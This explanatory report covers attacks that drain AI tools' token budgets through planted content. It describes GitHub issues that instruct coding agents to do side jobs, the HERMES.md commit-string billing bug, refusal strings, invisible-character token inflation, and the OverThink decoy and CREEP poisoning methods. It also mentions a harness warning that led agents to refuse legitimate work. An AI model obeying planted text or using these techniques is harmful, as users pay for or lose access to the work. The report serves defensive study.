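# Resource exhaustion attacks on AI tools through repositories, documents and other shared content

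## What does it mean to drain an AI tool through content someone else wrote?

A resource exhaustion attack on an AI tool makes the tool process far more text than its user's task needs, and the user pays for the processing. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's account. They write something the tool will later read, such as a file in a public code repository, a comment on a proposed change, a web page or the reply of a remote service. In this report, "shared content" means text that an AI tool reads and that someone other than its user can write.

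Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to explain an unfamiliar repository. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools to do things such as open a file or run a command, reading the results and choosing its next step. For a small project, reading four files and writing a few paragraphs might be enough. But someone has added a passage to the README, the project's introductory file, saying that nobody can describe the project correctly without reading a folder of very long logs. The agent reads the logs and gives a correct explanation, and the developer moves on, having paid for the agent to read all those logs even though they contributed nothing to the answer.

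### What the provider charges for

Providers count text in tokens, units that are often a few characters long. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for the Claude models, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a 500 kB research paper at about 125,000. Output tokens, the text the model generates, cost more than input tokens, the text that goes into it. On Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells for long coding jobs, a million input tokens cost $4 and a million output tokens $20. Output is more expensive because it takes more hardware time. As Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains, a model generates output one token at a time, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs of the model.

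Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider bills these thinking tokens as output even though the user may never look at them. According to Anthropic's cost documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the default thinking allowance can be tens of thousands of tokens per request. On Opus 5.5, 20,000 thinking tokens cost $0.40. A short piece of text can therefore be expensive if it causes the model to produce a lot of reasoning.

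The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, limits how much a single request can cost. Most current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and Anthropic charges the same rate per token however full the window is. Filling Opus 5.5's window once therefore costs about $4 in input. A larger loss requires a lot of output or many requests.

Agents make many requests. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness, the software that builds the model's input and runs its tools, resends the conversation each time. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude Code to fix one failing test. The model asks to read the test, asks to read the file under test, makes an edit, runs the tests, and writes a summary. This takes five requests, each containing the entire conversation up to that point. A tool return is what a tool sends back, and the retained history is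 the earlier messages and tool returns that the harness resends. Because this history grows with each step, cost tends to grow faster than the number of steps.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. If a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier work and charge less. On Opus 5.5, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, slightly more than ordinary input, and reading it back costs $0.20, a twentieth of the ordinary price. On most older Claude models, a cache read costs a tenth of the ordinary price. If text near the start of the request changes, the provider has to process everything after it again. It also has to reprocess the cached text if the cache expires between requests.

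### One ordinary run as a bill

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, write the cost of one request to a Claude model as a sum of four products: uncached input, output, cache writes and cache reads, each multiplied by its own rate. The developer's question about the repository can go through the same arithmetic. Assume, for round numbers, that the first request holds 20,000 tokens of tool descriptions, standing instructions and the question itself. Assume also that the agent reads four ordinary files, that each step adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation, and that the harness caches all input. At Opus 5.5 prices the run looks like this:

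| Request | Input read from cache | New input, written to cache | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20,000 | 500 | $0.110 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 500 | $0.039 |
| 3 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 500 | $0.040 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 500 | $0.041 |
| 5 | 35,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | $0.052 |
| Total | 110,000 | 40,000 | 3,000 | $0.282 |

The conversation never exceeds about 40,000 tokens, but the provider counts the same text up to five times, for a total of 150,000 input tokens. Without caching, the run would cost $0.66.

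If the first file the agent opens is 125,000 tokens longer, the length of that research paper, the total cost rises from $0.28 to $0.98. Writing the extra text to the cache costs $0.625, and reading it back in the three remaining requests costs another $0.075.

An amplification factor expresses this increase as consumption under attack divided by a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a lot. Relative to the cost of the honest run, the factor is 3.5. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) divides the total input of a session by the input of its first request. By that measure, the run with the long file scores 32.5, and the honest run scores 7.5 even though it involved no attack. Even when the factor is large, the loss may be less than a dollar.

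Real coding tasks are usually longer than this one. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in software projects. On average, these tasks took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and input drove the cost. When they looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest expense in every phase of the work. Each token was cheap, but there were so many that they cost more than anything else.

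They also found that the most expensive of the four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and that in extreme cases one run used up to 30 times as many tokens as another. This makes an attack hard to notice from the bill, because a planted text that doubles the cost of a task has the same effect as an unlucky run. Asking the agent for an estimate beforehand helps little, because the models' predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low.

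Anthropic says Claude Code costs companies an average of around $13 per developer per active day, and below $30 for 90% of users. *SkillBloat* (2026) tested tampered skills (packages of instructions that a user installs to extend an agent) and found that the cost of one extremely simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41. Such an increase is an annoyance if it happens once, but a real expense if it happens on every task or to every developer in a company.

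### Losing money or losing access

All of this assumes metered billing, where the customer pays for each token. Many people instead use AI tools on a subscription with a quota, which is the amount of use the plan includes in a given period. The same requests use up the quota, but the user sees no dollar figures. On Anthropic's team and enterprise plans, each member has an allowance that resets on a rolling five-hour window and a weekly one. When it runs out, Claude Code shows whether the user has hit the session or weekly limit and when the window will reset.

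A subscriber whose allowance is drained therefore loses access first. The loss can spread beyond the coding agent, since Anthropic counts Claude chat against the same allowance. If the company has turned on usage credits, which let people continue past the limit at extra charge, the attack costs money. The harm from a lost afternoon depends on what the developer needed to finish, which token counts don't measure.

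### Where the term "denial of wallet" comes from

Security researchers use the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that cheaply trigger computation the victim has to pay for. The term comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's small programs on demand and charges for the time each run takes. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021), the first academic analysis, defined the attack as deliberate, mass and continual triggering of such programs until the bill exhausts the victim's finances. It traces one of the earliest printed uses of the phrase to a slightly earlier report on serverless risks by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses. The worry about cloud bills goes back further. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) cites a 2008 essay by Hoff on "economic denial of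 sustainability".

Kelly and colleagues contrasted the attack with denial of service, in which a flood of requests knocks a website offline. A serverless site stays online because the cloud company adds capacity, which the site's owner pays for. They describe "leeches", programs that send requests for months, slowly enough to pass for real visitors. Using price lists, they projected that 1,000 machines, each sending 2,000 requests an hour, would cost a site's owner roughly $40,000 in a month. At the time, they knew of no publicly recorded attack.

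They also noticed that a cap on use turns denial of wallet back into denial of service, because the program stops when it reaches the cap. AI subscriptions have such a cap, so an attack locks subscribers out, while customers who pay by usage get a bill.

In Kelly's setting, the attacker sends the requests. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes the same setting for language models. In its account of denial of wallet, an attacker initiates "a high volume of operations" on a service that pays per use. OWASP has since moved the risk from tenth place to sixth in the August 2026 edition of its ranking. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary of the new list by the security firm Citadelo, links the danger partly to agents, which can turn one request into many operations, so counting requests is no longer enough.

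In an attack through shared content, the developer's own agent sends the requests, from the developer's machine, for a task the developer asked for. A limit on requests from strangers therefore doesn't stop them. The attack also differs from the theft of an API key, the secret code that lets a program use an account. A thief with a key runs their own jobs on the victim's account, and the victim can stop this by cancelling the key. That remedy doesn't apply to an attack through shared content, because no key was stolen.

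### What the attacker can and cannot do

Zhang and colleagues, who credit Kelly's group for the term, describe an attacker who controls what a remote service sends back to a user's agent. The attacker can lengthen replies or adapt them to the agent's requests, but cannot change the user's task, the harness's instructions or its budget settings, and has no credentials for the victim's model provider. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, let the attacker use a wider range of material, including documents, database records and error messages, but likewise assume the attacker cannot alter the accounting.

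Attackers can reach a coding agent through a repository in several ways. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) covers insecure code rather than resource exhaustion, and it studies instruction files, which a coding agent loads as guidance for a project. The routes it lists would also work for resource exhaustion: an untrusted repository or template, a pull request (a proposed change to the code), a compromised account, or a compromised dependency (outside code that the project relies on). In every case the developer's own request is harmless.

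Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful even when the agent finishes the task, because the excess cost is itself the harm. The attacker may well prefer that the agent finish, since a user who gets a good answer has little reason to check the usage page.

An attacker who plants text can't control when victims' agents read it or how many do, whereas someone flooding a website decides how many requests to send. Zhang and colleagues start their analysis after the agent has called the service, and they do not estimate how often an attacker could get that far. Like most measurements in this field, theirs cover the resources a drain uses once it begins.

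### Why the text may contain no instruction

The passage in the README worked by indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions in content that a model reads for the user. The model receives the user's question and the file's contents as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably tell which sentences carry the user's authority. So it may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction to follow.

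*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) lists 43 attacks that planted instructions for coding agents on GitHub, the largest host of public code, in places such as READMEs and issues (bug reports or change requests). In one, an account filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, requiring any agent that took up the work to star all of the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the repository before fixing anything. The text was plain English and exploited no software flaw. Of the 43, 19 aimed to steal secrets, 16 to make the agent do a side job and 8 to forge an agent's verdict. Running up a bill is not among these aims, though a side job also spends the victim's tokens.

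An attacker can also drain an AI tool without giving it any instructions, which sets draining apart from theft or sabotage. Stealing a password through an agent requires getting it to do something its user did not ask for, but lengthening what the agent was going to read anyway can be enough to raise the bill. Anthropic gives an innocent example in which a test program prints one line for each of 400 passing tests. Claude Code moves outputs over 30,000 characters into a separate file and keeps only a preview in the conversation. This output is under that limit, so all 400 lines stay in the conversation and are sent again with every later request. A contributor could produce the same effect on purpose by making a project's tests print more.

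Zhang and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as optional. A reply from a remote service can be correctly formatted, relevant to the task and within content rules, but still several times longer than necessary. Short text can also cost developers money. In the Claude Code billing cases of 2026, a string in a commit message, the short note saved with a code change, led to extra charges for requests that would otherwise have counted against developers' quotas.

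## How did a string in a commit message use up developers' quotas?

Claude Code normally charges subscribers by the token only after they have used up their plan's quota, and only if they have turned on usage credits, which Anthropic called "extra usage" at the time. In late April 2026, developers discovered that a few characters in a project's commit history could cause their requests to be billed by the token while most of their quota was still unused. The requests did not get longer, so counting tokens would not have revealed the problem.

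The problem grew out of a ban that Anthropic introduced on 4 April, which stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans in third-party harnesses such as OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs around the clock. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* links the ban to caching. Anthropic built its own tools to reuse cached text as often as possible. A harness that caches less makes the same work more expensive for Anthropic, which still collects the same monthly fee. To enforce the ban, Anthropic needed a way to recognise which harness a request came from.

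### The HERMES.md case

On 25 April a GitHub user named sasha-id reported that Claude Code had spent $200.98 of extra-usage credit while the dashboard for their Max 20x plan showed 86% of the week's capacity remaining. Arthur recounts in *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision* that sasha-id found the cause by elimination. They cloned the repository, tested branches with separate histories, and narrowed the commit messages down to a single string, "HERMES.md". Hermes is another agent, similar to OpenClaw.

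A recent commit message containing "HERMES.md" triggered the charge, but "hermes.md", "HERMES.txt" and "AGENTS.md" didn't. A file called HERMES.md had no effect if the commit message didn't mention it. To let others check, sasha-id published a short script that created a new project, made one commit with the string in its message, and asked Claude to say hello. Claude Code returned an error indicating that the user was out of extra usage.

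So the string could do either kind of harm. It cost developers money while their accounts had credit, and once the credit ran out, it kept them from using a plan that still had most of its quota left.

Anthropic's support desk at first refused a refund, telling the user it was "unable to issue compensation for degraded service or technical errors" that led to incorrect billing. A discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, mirrored on the site frontpage, quotes the reply. One commenter there complained that an Anthropic employee had responded to the bug report by saying the bug was fixed, but had ignored the request for money.

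The company later reversed its decision. trq_, who introduced himself on the forum as Thariq from the Claude Code team, promised everyone affected a full refund, plus usage credits equal to their monthly subscription. He said the support process had no way to pass such a complex bug to engineers. He didn't say how many people the bug had affected, so sasha-id's $200.98 is a poor basis for estimating the total.

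### The OpenClaw reports

On 30 April the developer Theo Browne posted that mentioning OpenClaw could cause a similar failure. The version people tested used a commit message that named OpenClaw's message format in a fragment of JSON, a common format for structured data. Readers of Hacker News tried it on their own accounts and got different results. A day later, Torchia ran a series of tests in a public repository and documented them in *I tried to reproduce the OpenClaw case in Claude Code*.

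| Who | What they did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| abdullin | Put the JSON fragment in a commit message and typed "hi" | Immediate disconnection, and session usage at 100% |
| margalabargala | Tried to reproduce abdullin's result | No jump to 100%, but an error saying the account was out of extra usage |
| flutas | Sent the prompt exactly as posted | A $0.20 charge to extra usage |
| isoprophlex and deaux | Tried to reproduce the result | No effect |
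| adriand | Used Claude Code for weeks to manage an OpenClaw installation | No problems |
| Torchia | Put eight spellings of "OpenClaw" in commit messages, on Claude Code 2.1.126 | No block and no visible change in billing |

A switch to extra usage could explain both the error, on accounts without credit, and the $0.20 charge, on accounts with credit. That amount is ordinary for a metered request, since the first request in the earlier worked example cost $0.11. The user flutas assumed nothing had happened until they checked their extra-usage balance, so some of the people who saw no effect may also have been charged without noticing.

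The jump to 100% is harder to explain. A one-word prompt in an empty project can't have used enough tokens to exhaust a session's allowance. Either Anthropic's system marked the allowance as used up or the display was wrong, and the reports don't show which.

Torchia's tests don't settle it either, because the eight spellings didn't include the JSON fragment. The tests count against the broader claim that the name alone was enough, which Torchia made in an earlier version of the post and then withdrew. Torchia lists several factors that could explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed, including the software version, the subscriber's plan, the region and settings on Anthropic's servers. Commenters also suspected that Anthropic was testing the rule on only some accounts, or had already turned it off.

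### From the commit message to the bill

Claude Code collects information about a project from git, the program that records the project's history. It adds this information to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. A commit message can therefore reach the model even when the user types only "hi". A check for third-party harnesses then matched the name in that text, and the request went to extra usage.

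Anthropic confirmed the main steps in this process for HERMES.md. The company blamed its "3rd party harness detection and how we pull git status into the system prompt" in an apology that a user quoted beneath trq_'s comment. Its support desk had already described the result as incorrect billing routing.

Users inferred the details. The check was sensitive to capital letters, which suggests that it compared characters, though some commenters thought a language model might be detecting the string. Arthur places the check on Anthropic's servers, which would explain why two people running the same software could see different results. Anthropic's explanation didn't cover the OpenClaw reports. The argument that the same mechanism was involved there is based on the similarity between the two cases, since in both a harness's name appeared in a commit message and a complaint about extra usage followed.

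Anthropic has changed its plans for third-party use since then. In May it announced a separate monthly credit, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan, but it put the change on hold on 15 June. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), third-party apps at that point still drew on subscription limits. But in July a post on the blog Invidious Musings, *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, described a third-party harness that still warned of per-token charges, and the blogger reported paying them. An update of 7 October confirms that the one-line command used in these tests counts against the subscription when the user is signed in with a plan, but it doesn't mention third-party apps.

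### The attack that commenters proposed

In all the tests, people wrote the commit message themselves, but commenters on Hacker News soon pointed out that somebody else could write it. One wondered whether projects opposed to AI might put the string in their commits or documentation, so that a developer who cloned the project and opened it in Claude Code would lose their quota. Another suggested putting it in pull requests, since many projects have an AI tool review them automatically. Others proposed an AGENTS.md file, or white text on a white background in a blog post, which an agent doing research would read but a human visitor wouldn't see.

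These were proposals, and the first fits the known mechanism best because a project's maintainers control its commit messages and Claude Code picks them up automatically. A pull request could also carry the string in its commits, but the reviewing tool would have to load them into its prompt and run on a subscription. A tool billed through the API is already metered, so there is no quota for the string to bypass.

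The web page is the weakest of the proposals. Anthropic's explanation concerned git information in the system prompt, whereas a web page reaches the model later, as a tool return. One user had also managed OpenClaw through Claude Code for weeks without trouble, though the name must have reached the model many times. Another commenter asserted that the text would work anywhere in the prompt. The main evidence that a web page could have this effect comes from a user who gave Claude a link to OpenClaw's website, after which the chat ended and the five-hour limit appeared. That user said it might have been a coincidence.

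### The refusal string

People in the same discussion also brought up a string with a different purpose. Since Claude 4, Anthropic has run classifiers that can stop a reply partway through if they detect a possible policy violation. Developers need to test how their applications handle the unfinished reply, so the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* included a long string that triggered a refusal.

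Anyone could paste that string into a web page or a repository. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the effect could last because the string stays in the conversation history, so Claude refuses each new request until someone removes the string or starts a new conversation. An attacker could use this to stop a workflow that depends on Claude, such as reviewing code or sorting support tickets.

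Reports differ on how well the string worked. Aphyr, in *Blocking Claude*, put it on every page of a blog to deter AI-generated spam, and showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pausing the chat when asked about a page. The string worked only inside an HTML `<code>` tag, and Claude often read a cached copy of the page instead of fetching the new one. On Hacker News, one commenter had put the string in a public repository without knowing whether it helped. Another had tried it on Opus 4.7 and found that the model carried on and could even repeat it. A third said that models ignored such strings in hacking competitions.

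The dates explain much of the disagreement. Frichette now marks the technique as deprecated because Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. The test string is also missing from the May and November 2026 versions of Anthropic's documentation, *Streaming refusals*. Aphyr's formatting problem may explain some of the earlier failures.

Even when the string worked, it was a poor way to run up a bill. Anthropic charged for output only up to the point of refusal, so a refusal tends to make a request cheaper. The added cost comes from retrying the request. Anthropic now recommends retrying on a different Claude model, and offers a credit so that the customer doesn't pay twice to cache the conversation. Without that credit, caching a 200,000-token conversation again would cost $1 at Opus 5.5's rate. An attacker could cause the same refusals without the test string if other text can set off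 the real classifier. One commenter suggested scattering remarks about malicious uses through a project's code, but reported no test of the idea.

### Billing rules that outsiders can trigger

The HERMES.md bug made the same text more expensive to process, whereas most ways of exhausting an AI tool's resources make it process more text. The bug's amplification factor in tokens was therefore 1, and a harness that limits tokens would not have caught it. A filter for long files or suspicious instructions would also have missed it, because "HERMES.md" is a plausible file name and the commit message didn't tell the model to do anything.

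Arthur identifies two faults in using a text match to decide who pays. The match can't distinguish a name inserted by a third-party harness from the same name in a colleague's old commit message. It also gives no notice, so the customer sees what looks like a quota error and has to work out the hidden rule. The check is also poor at catching the people it was meant for, because a harness maker who learns which string triggers it can change that string. A developer whose commit message happens to contain the string has no reason to look for it.

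Arthur groups these cases with another Claude Code fault, in which the harness attached a malware warning to every file the agent read. The warning added 20,000 to 40,000 tokens to a session with 50 to 100 file reads, and led some agents to refuse legitimate work. But it appeared whatever the files contained, so an outsider couldn't use it to target anyone.

One user who replied to trq_ argued that Anthropic should reject a request from a forbidden harness with a plain error instead of billing it differently. That would prevent the surprise charge, although a planted string could still lock a developer out. Another user asked why the system could charge for extra usage before the ordinary quota had run out. A rule against that would have saved sasha-id the $200.98, whatever the check had matched.

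Arthur prefers a separate model that examines requests after the fact, changes the billing only when it finds a confirmed pattern, and keeps a log that the customer can inspect. A commenter on Hacker News objected that examining every session might cost more than the abuse it prevented. The model would also be reading text that outsiders can write, so planted instructions could influence its decisions.

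One user proposed instead that Claude Code cryptographically sign its requests, so that Anthropic could recognise its own software without reading the conversation. The user conceded that a determined subscriber might extract the key from the program on their own machine. Someone who can only write a commit message has no access to that key.

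## How can a document make a single model call cost more?

The HERMES.md string left the number of tokens unchanged and altered how Anthropic charged for them. A planted document usually raises the number itself. For one call to a model, the bill is:

cost = (uncached input × input price) + (cached input × cache-read price) + ((answer + reasoning) × output price)

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.20 for input read from the cache and $20 for output. One output token costs as much as five fresh input tokens or 100 cached ones. Reasoning is billed as output, and *CoIn* (2025), a proposal for auditing hidden reasoning, notes that it often makes up most of the billed tokens. An attacker with room for only a short passage therefore adds the most cost by making the model produce more output.

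### Adding input

The simplest method is to make the document long, like the 125,000-token file in the earlier worked example. But the attacker needs somewhere to put that much text, and anyone who opens the file will see how long it is.

Cached input is cheap, so an attacker would add more to the cost of a call by stopping the provider from using the cache than by adding cached input. Reading a 200,000-token conversation from the cache costs $0.04, while processing it as fresh input costs $0.80. To force fresh processing, the attacker would have to change something near the beginning of the request. A web page can't do this because it is added at the end of the conversation, but project information in the system prompt could if the harness refreshed it between requests. This attack is inferred from the pricing rules and hasn't been measured.

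### Characters that take several tokens

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary. Common words often have their own token, but the tokenizer builds rare characters from smaller pieces. Cook (2025), in *chatgpt tokens and unicode*, counted 100,256 possible tokens for GPT-3.5 and 155,063 characters in Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters. The snowman symbol takes two tokens and the rocket emoji takes three.

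Some Unicode characters don't appear on screen. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, used them to watermark documents so that owners could later find out whether someone had trained a model on their text. To see whether the marks would reach a model, they put each of 130 invisible characters after a letter and counted the extra tokens. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, 64 of the characters added four tokens each, 42 added three, and the rest added one or two, for an average of 3.2. If four letters of ordinary English make about one token, an invisible character adds about as many tokens as 13 letters.

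GitHub, Wikipedia, Reddit and LinkedIn also preserved all 130 characters in published text, though Reddit and LinkedIn converted some into an escaped form. PDF files kept at most 20. Any number of these invisible characters can follow one visible character. Butler's *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji* shows that a single emoji can carry any amount of hidden data in variation selectors, invisible codes that normally adjust how the preceding character looks. Tokenizers generally keep these codes.

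This matters most where a harness limits text by character count. Claude Code, for example, limits tool outputs to 30,000 characters. Ordinary English just under that limit is about 7,500 tokens, or $0.03 on Opus 5.5. The same number of characters that take four tokens each would be 120,000 tokens, or $0.48. Li and colleagues didn't test Claude's tokenizer, so the real figure may differ. Tokenizers also change between versions of a model. The programmer Simon Willison found that a text of 5,039 tokens on Claude Opus 4.6 was 7,335 tokens on Opus 4.7, at the same price per token.

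A limit counted in tokens removes this advantage. The attacker can still hide the text from a human reviewer, who sees a short file, but a long file of plain text would cost the same to process.

### Making the answer longer

A model's reply ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches the provider's output cap. Well before coding agents existed, researchers were looking for inputs that make models run longer.

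In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched for inputs that used as much energy and time as possible without being longer. One of their methods kept a pool of inputs, measured how long each took to process and bred new ones from the slowest. The resulting inputs often raised language models' energy use and delay thirtyfold. A 50-character input slowed Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Part of the effect came from tokenization. The word "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but one wrong letter raises that to seven. The attack targeted the company running the model, since services at the time could charge per query regardless of the energy used.

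*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that directly lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which ends a model's reply. Engorgio adds up the probabilities the model assigns to that token at every position in a text, then uses the model's gradients to find a short prompt, 32 tokens by default, that makes the sum small. A second term favours text to which the model assigns high probability, which keeps the long reply from veering off and ending early. On 13 open models, outputs became roughly 2 to 13 times longer, usually reaching over 90% of the length limit.

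With Engorgio, the attacker needs access to the model's weights and sends the prompt, which looks like gibberish. The attack also depends on the model's output being predictable. When Dong and colleagues raised the randomness setting from 0.1 to 0.7, the share of replies reaching the length limit on one model, StableLM, fell from 98% to 33%. Most tests stopped at 1,024 tokens, which would cost two cents at Opus 5.5's output price.

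They also tried simply asking for a longer answer. The average length rose from 622 to 1,005 tokens on LLaMA-30B, a model without chat training, but fell from 232 to 82 on the chat model Samantha. Those models are too old to show how a current one would respond. But a user who asked a short question will notice a very long answer.

### OverThink: a puzzle inside the page

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that lengthens a model's reasoning but leaves its answer alone. The attacker plants an unrelated problem as a decoy in a page that the victim's application will read. The model works through the decoy, then answers the user's question correctly.

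Kumar and colleagues compared how much reasoning different problems produced in order to choose a decoy. A problem's difficulty for humans was a poor predictor. A Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens across three models, while a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. They think the best decoys consist of many small steps that a model can check and redo. Their main tests use a Markov decision process, a planning exercise in which the solver calculates the long-run value of moving between states. It averaged 14,932 tokens.

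A language model then improves the decoy by writing variations on the best versions so far. The target model, or a stand-in for it, solves each variation several times. Each variation's score is the average logarithm of the reasoning length across those runs, so one unusually long run doesn't dominate.

The passage must also give the model a reason to solve the decoy problem. When the instructions told the model to solve it silently and gave no reason, the model tended to skip the work. Kumar and colleagues therefore make a trivial detail of the answer depend on the decoy's result. The wording also matters, because the model treated one version of the decoy as suspicious and ignored it. An attacker can write the passage as a general template that fits any page or tailor it to the subject of a particular page.

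They tested nine models with the general template. The table shows results for four of them on two sets of questions: FreshQA, which they paired with Wikipedia articles, and SQuAD, which comes with short passages. The last column gives the cost of the extra reasoning at Opus 5.5's output rate, so that the rows are comparable.

| Model | Questions | Reasoning tokens, clean page | Reasoning tokens, with decoy | Factor | Extra cost |
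|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | $0.13 |
| o1 | SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | $0.15 |
| o3-mini | FreshQA | 560 | 2,180 | 4 | $0.03 |
| o3-mini | SQuAD | 140 | 4,900 | 35 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5 | FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 | 6 | $0.06 |
| GPT-5 | SQuAD | 150 | 2,940 | 20 | $0.06 |
| Claude 3.7 | FreshQA | 340 | 1,710 | 5 | $0.03 |
| Claude 3.7 | SQuAD | 140 | 2,870 | 20 | $0.05 |

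The factor of 46 is the paper's best-known result, but it is that high largely because the baseline was low. On o1, the decoy added about 7,000 tokens on both question sets. SQuAD's questions needed less reasoning without the decoy, so its factor is more than three times the other set's, even though the added cost is almost the same.

Answers mostly stayed correct on these two sets. Accuracy was less consistent on MuSR, a set of multi-step inference puzzles, where Claude 3.7's score on murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%. An optimised decoy written for the particular page lengthened reasoning more than the template did. It raised GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA to about 15,500 tokens, which cost $0.31 at the same rate, and left accuracy at 86%.

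The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model. A decoy optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning twelvefold, slightly more than one optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. If a chatbot charges a flat fee, the company running it pays for the extra reasoning, not the person asking the question.

### Do newer models resist it?

Kumar and colleagues have since added models from 2026. Claude Fable 5 produced 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. They quote a price of $50 per million tokens for Fable 5, so 3,900 tokens cost about $0.20.

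They conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. The evidence is thin, because the comparison is between two attacked models, and a model that reasons more on every question would also score higher. The table above also contains a counterexample, since GPT-5 used fewer tokens than the older o3-mini on SQuAD, though it used more on FreshQA.

In their tests, coding agents are asked to write small programs such as a blackjack game, with the decoy in a README, the code or a skill. These runs can involve several calls, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for single questions. Average reasoning rose by a factor of at most 4.3 in Codex with GPT-5.4, 2.8 in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and 12.7 in OpenCode with Kimi K2.6. In Claude Code, a decoy in the README or the code had little effect, with factors of 1.4 and 1.1. The paper's abstract gives a factor of 17 for coding agents,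 which is higher than any of these averages. Single runs can exceed that, and in one OpenCode run on the blackjack game, reasoning rose by a factor of 45, from 215 tokens to 9,693.

A poisoned document can increase other output as well as reasoning. Claude Code's output tokens rose from 2,495 to 10,545 with a poisoned skill, partly because agents wrote extra files to solve the decoy. Every program still passed its tests. Adding irrelevant details to an image had a weaker effect, raising reasoning 1.5 times on Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.7 times on Kimi K2.6.

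In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the decoy raised o1's reasoning from 350 to 4,940 tokens at low reasoning effort and from 810 to 10,180 at high effort. The low setting roughly halved the number of extra tokens, though the proportional increase was slightly larger (about 14-fold, compared with 13-fold).

### Getting the document in front of the model

OverThink's tests place the decoy in text that the model is certain to read, as when a developer points an agent at a particular repository. Many other applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks a few documents from a large collection and adds them to the user's question. In these applications, a poisoned document can raise the cost of a call only if the search program picks it.

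In *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search program would retrieve documents containing OverThink's general template. The program retrieved them for 42% of questions in the HotpotQA collection, 3% in Natural Questions and none in MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, the expected increase in tokens was only 3%.

The attack method CREEP trains a language model to write documents that the victim's search program will select. The attacker first asks the victim's system a target question and records the answer and the sources it cites. A rewriting agent then alters one of those sources, which the search program has already selected. A generating agent writes a new document from the question and answer alone.

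Either agent can follow one of three strategies:

- **Decoy:** The agent works a puzzle into the document. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 solve a collection of puzzles and kept those that took the most tokens.
- **Contradiction:** The agent adds plausible claims that conflict with the facts behind the correct answer, so the model has to work out which to believe.
- **Open-ended:** The agent receives only the goals and chooses its own method.

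Training then rewards documents by this formula:

reward = retrieved × (purity + 0.3) × token ratio

"Retrieved" is 1 if the search program returns the document and 0 if it doesn't, so a document that isn't returned scores 0. Purity is the stealth score, with half a point for a correct answer and half for a reply that shows no trace of manipulation. The token ratio is token consumption with the poisoned document divided by consumption without it. A document that triples consumption with full purity scores 3.9. A document with zero purity has to raise consumption thirteenfold to get the same score.

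At each step the agent writes three documents, and the training algorithm compares them with the best three from earlier steps. If it compared the new documents only with each other, it would count the best of them as a success even when all three had failed.

Liu and colleagues tested CREEP on 100 questions from each collection, with the search program passing five documents to the model. These are the results of the generating agent on Natural Questions:

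| Model | Strategy | Retrieved | Retrieved, answer correct | Retrieved, no visible trace | Token factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Contradiction | 85% | 64% | 21% | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | Open-ended | 82% | 77% | 68% | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Contradiction | 91% | 58% | 43% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Open-ended | 84% | 79% | 79% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Contradiction | 86% | 44% | 29% | 1.9 |
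| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-ended | 81% | 71% | 73% | 1.2 |
| Qwen-turbo | Contradiction | 92% | 77% | 57% | 2.5 |
| Qwen-turbo | Open-ended | 81% | 79% | 74% | 1.2 |

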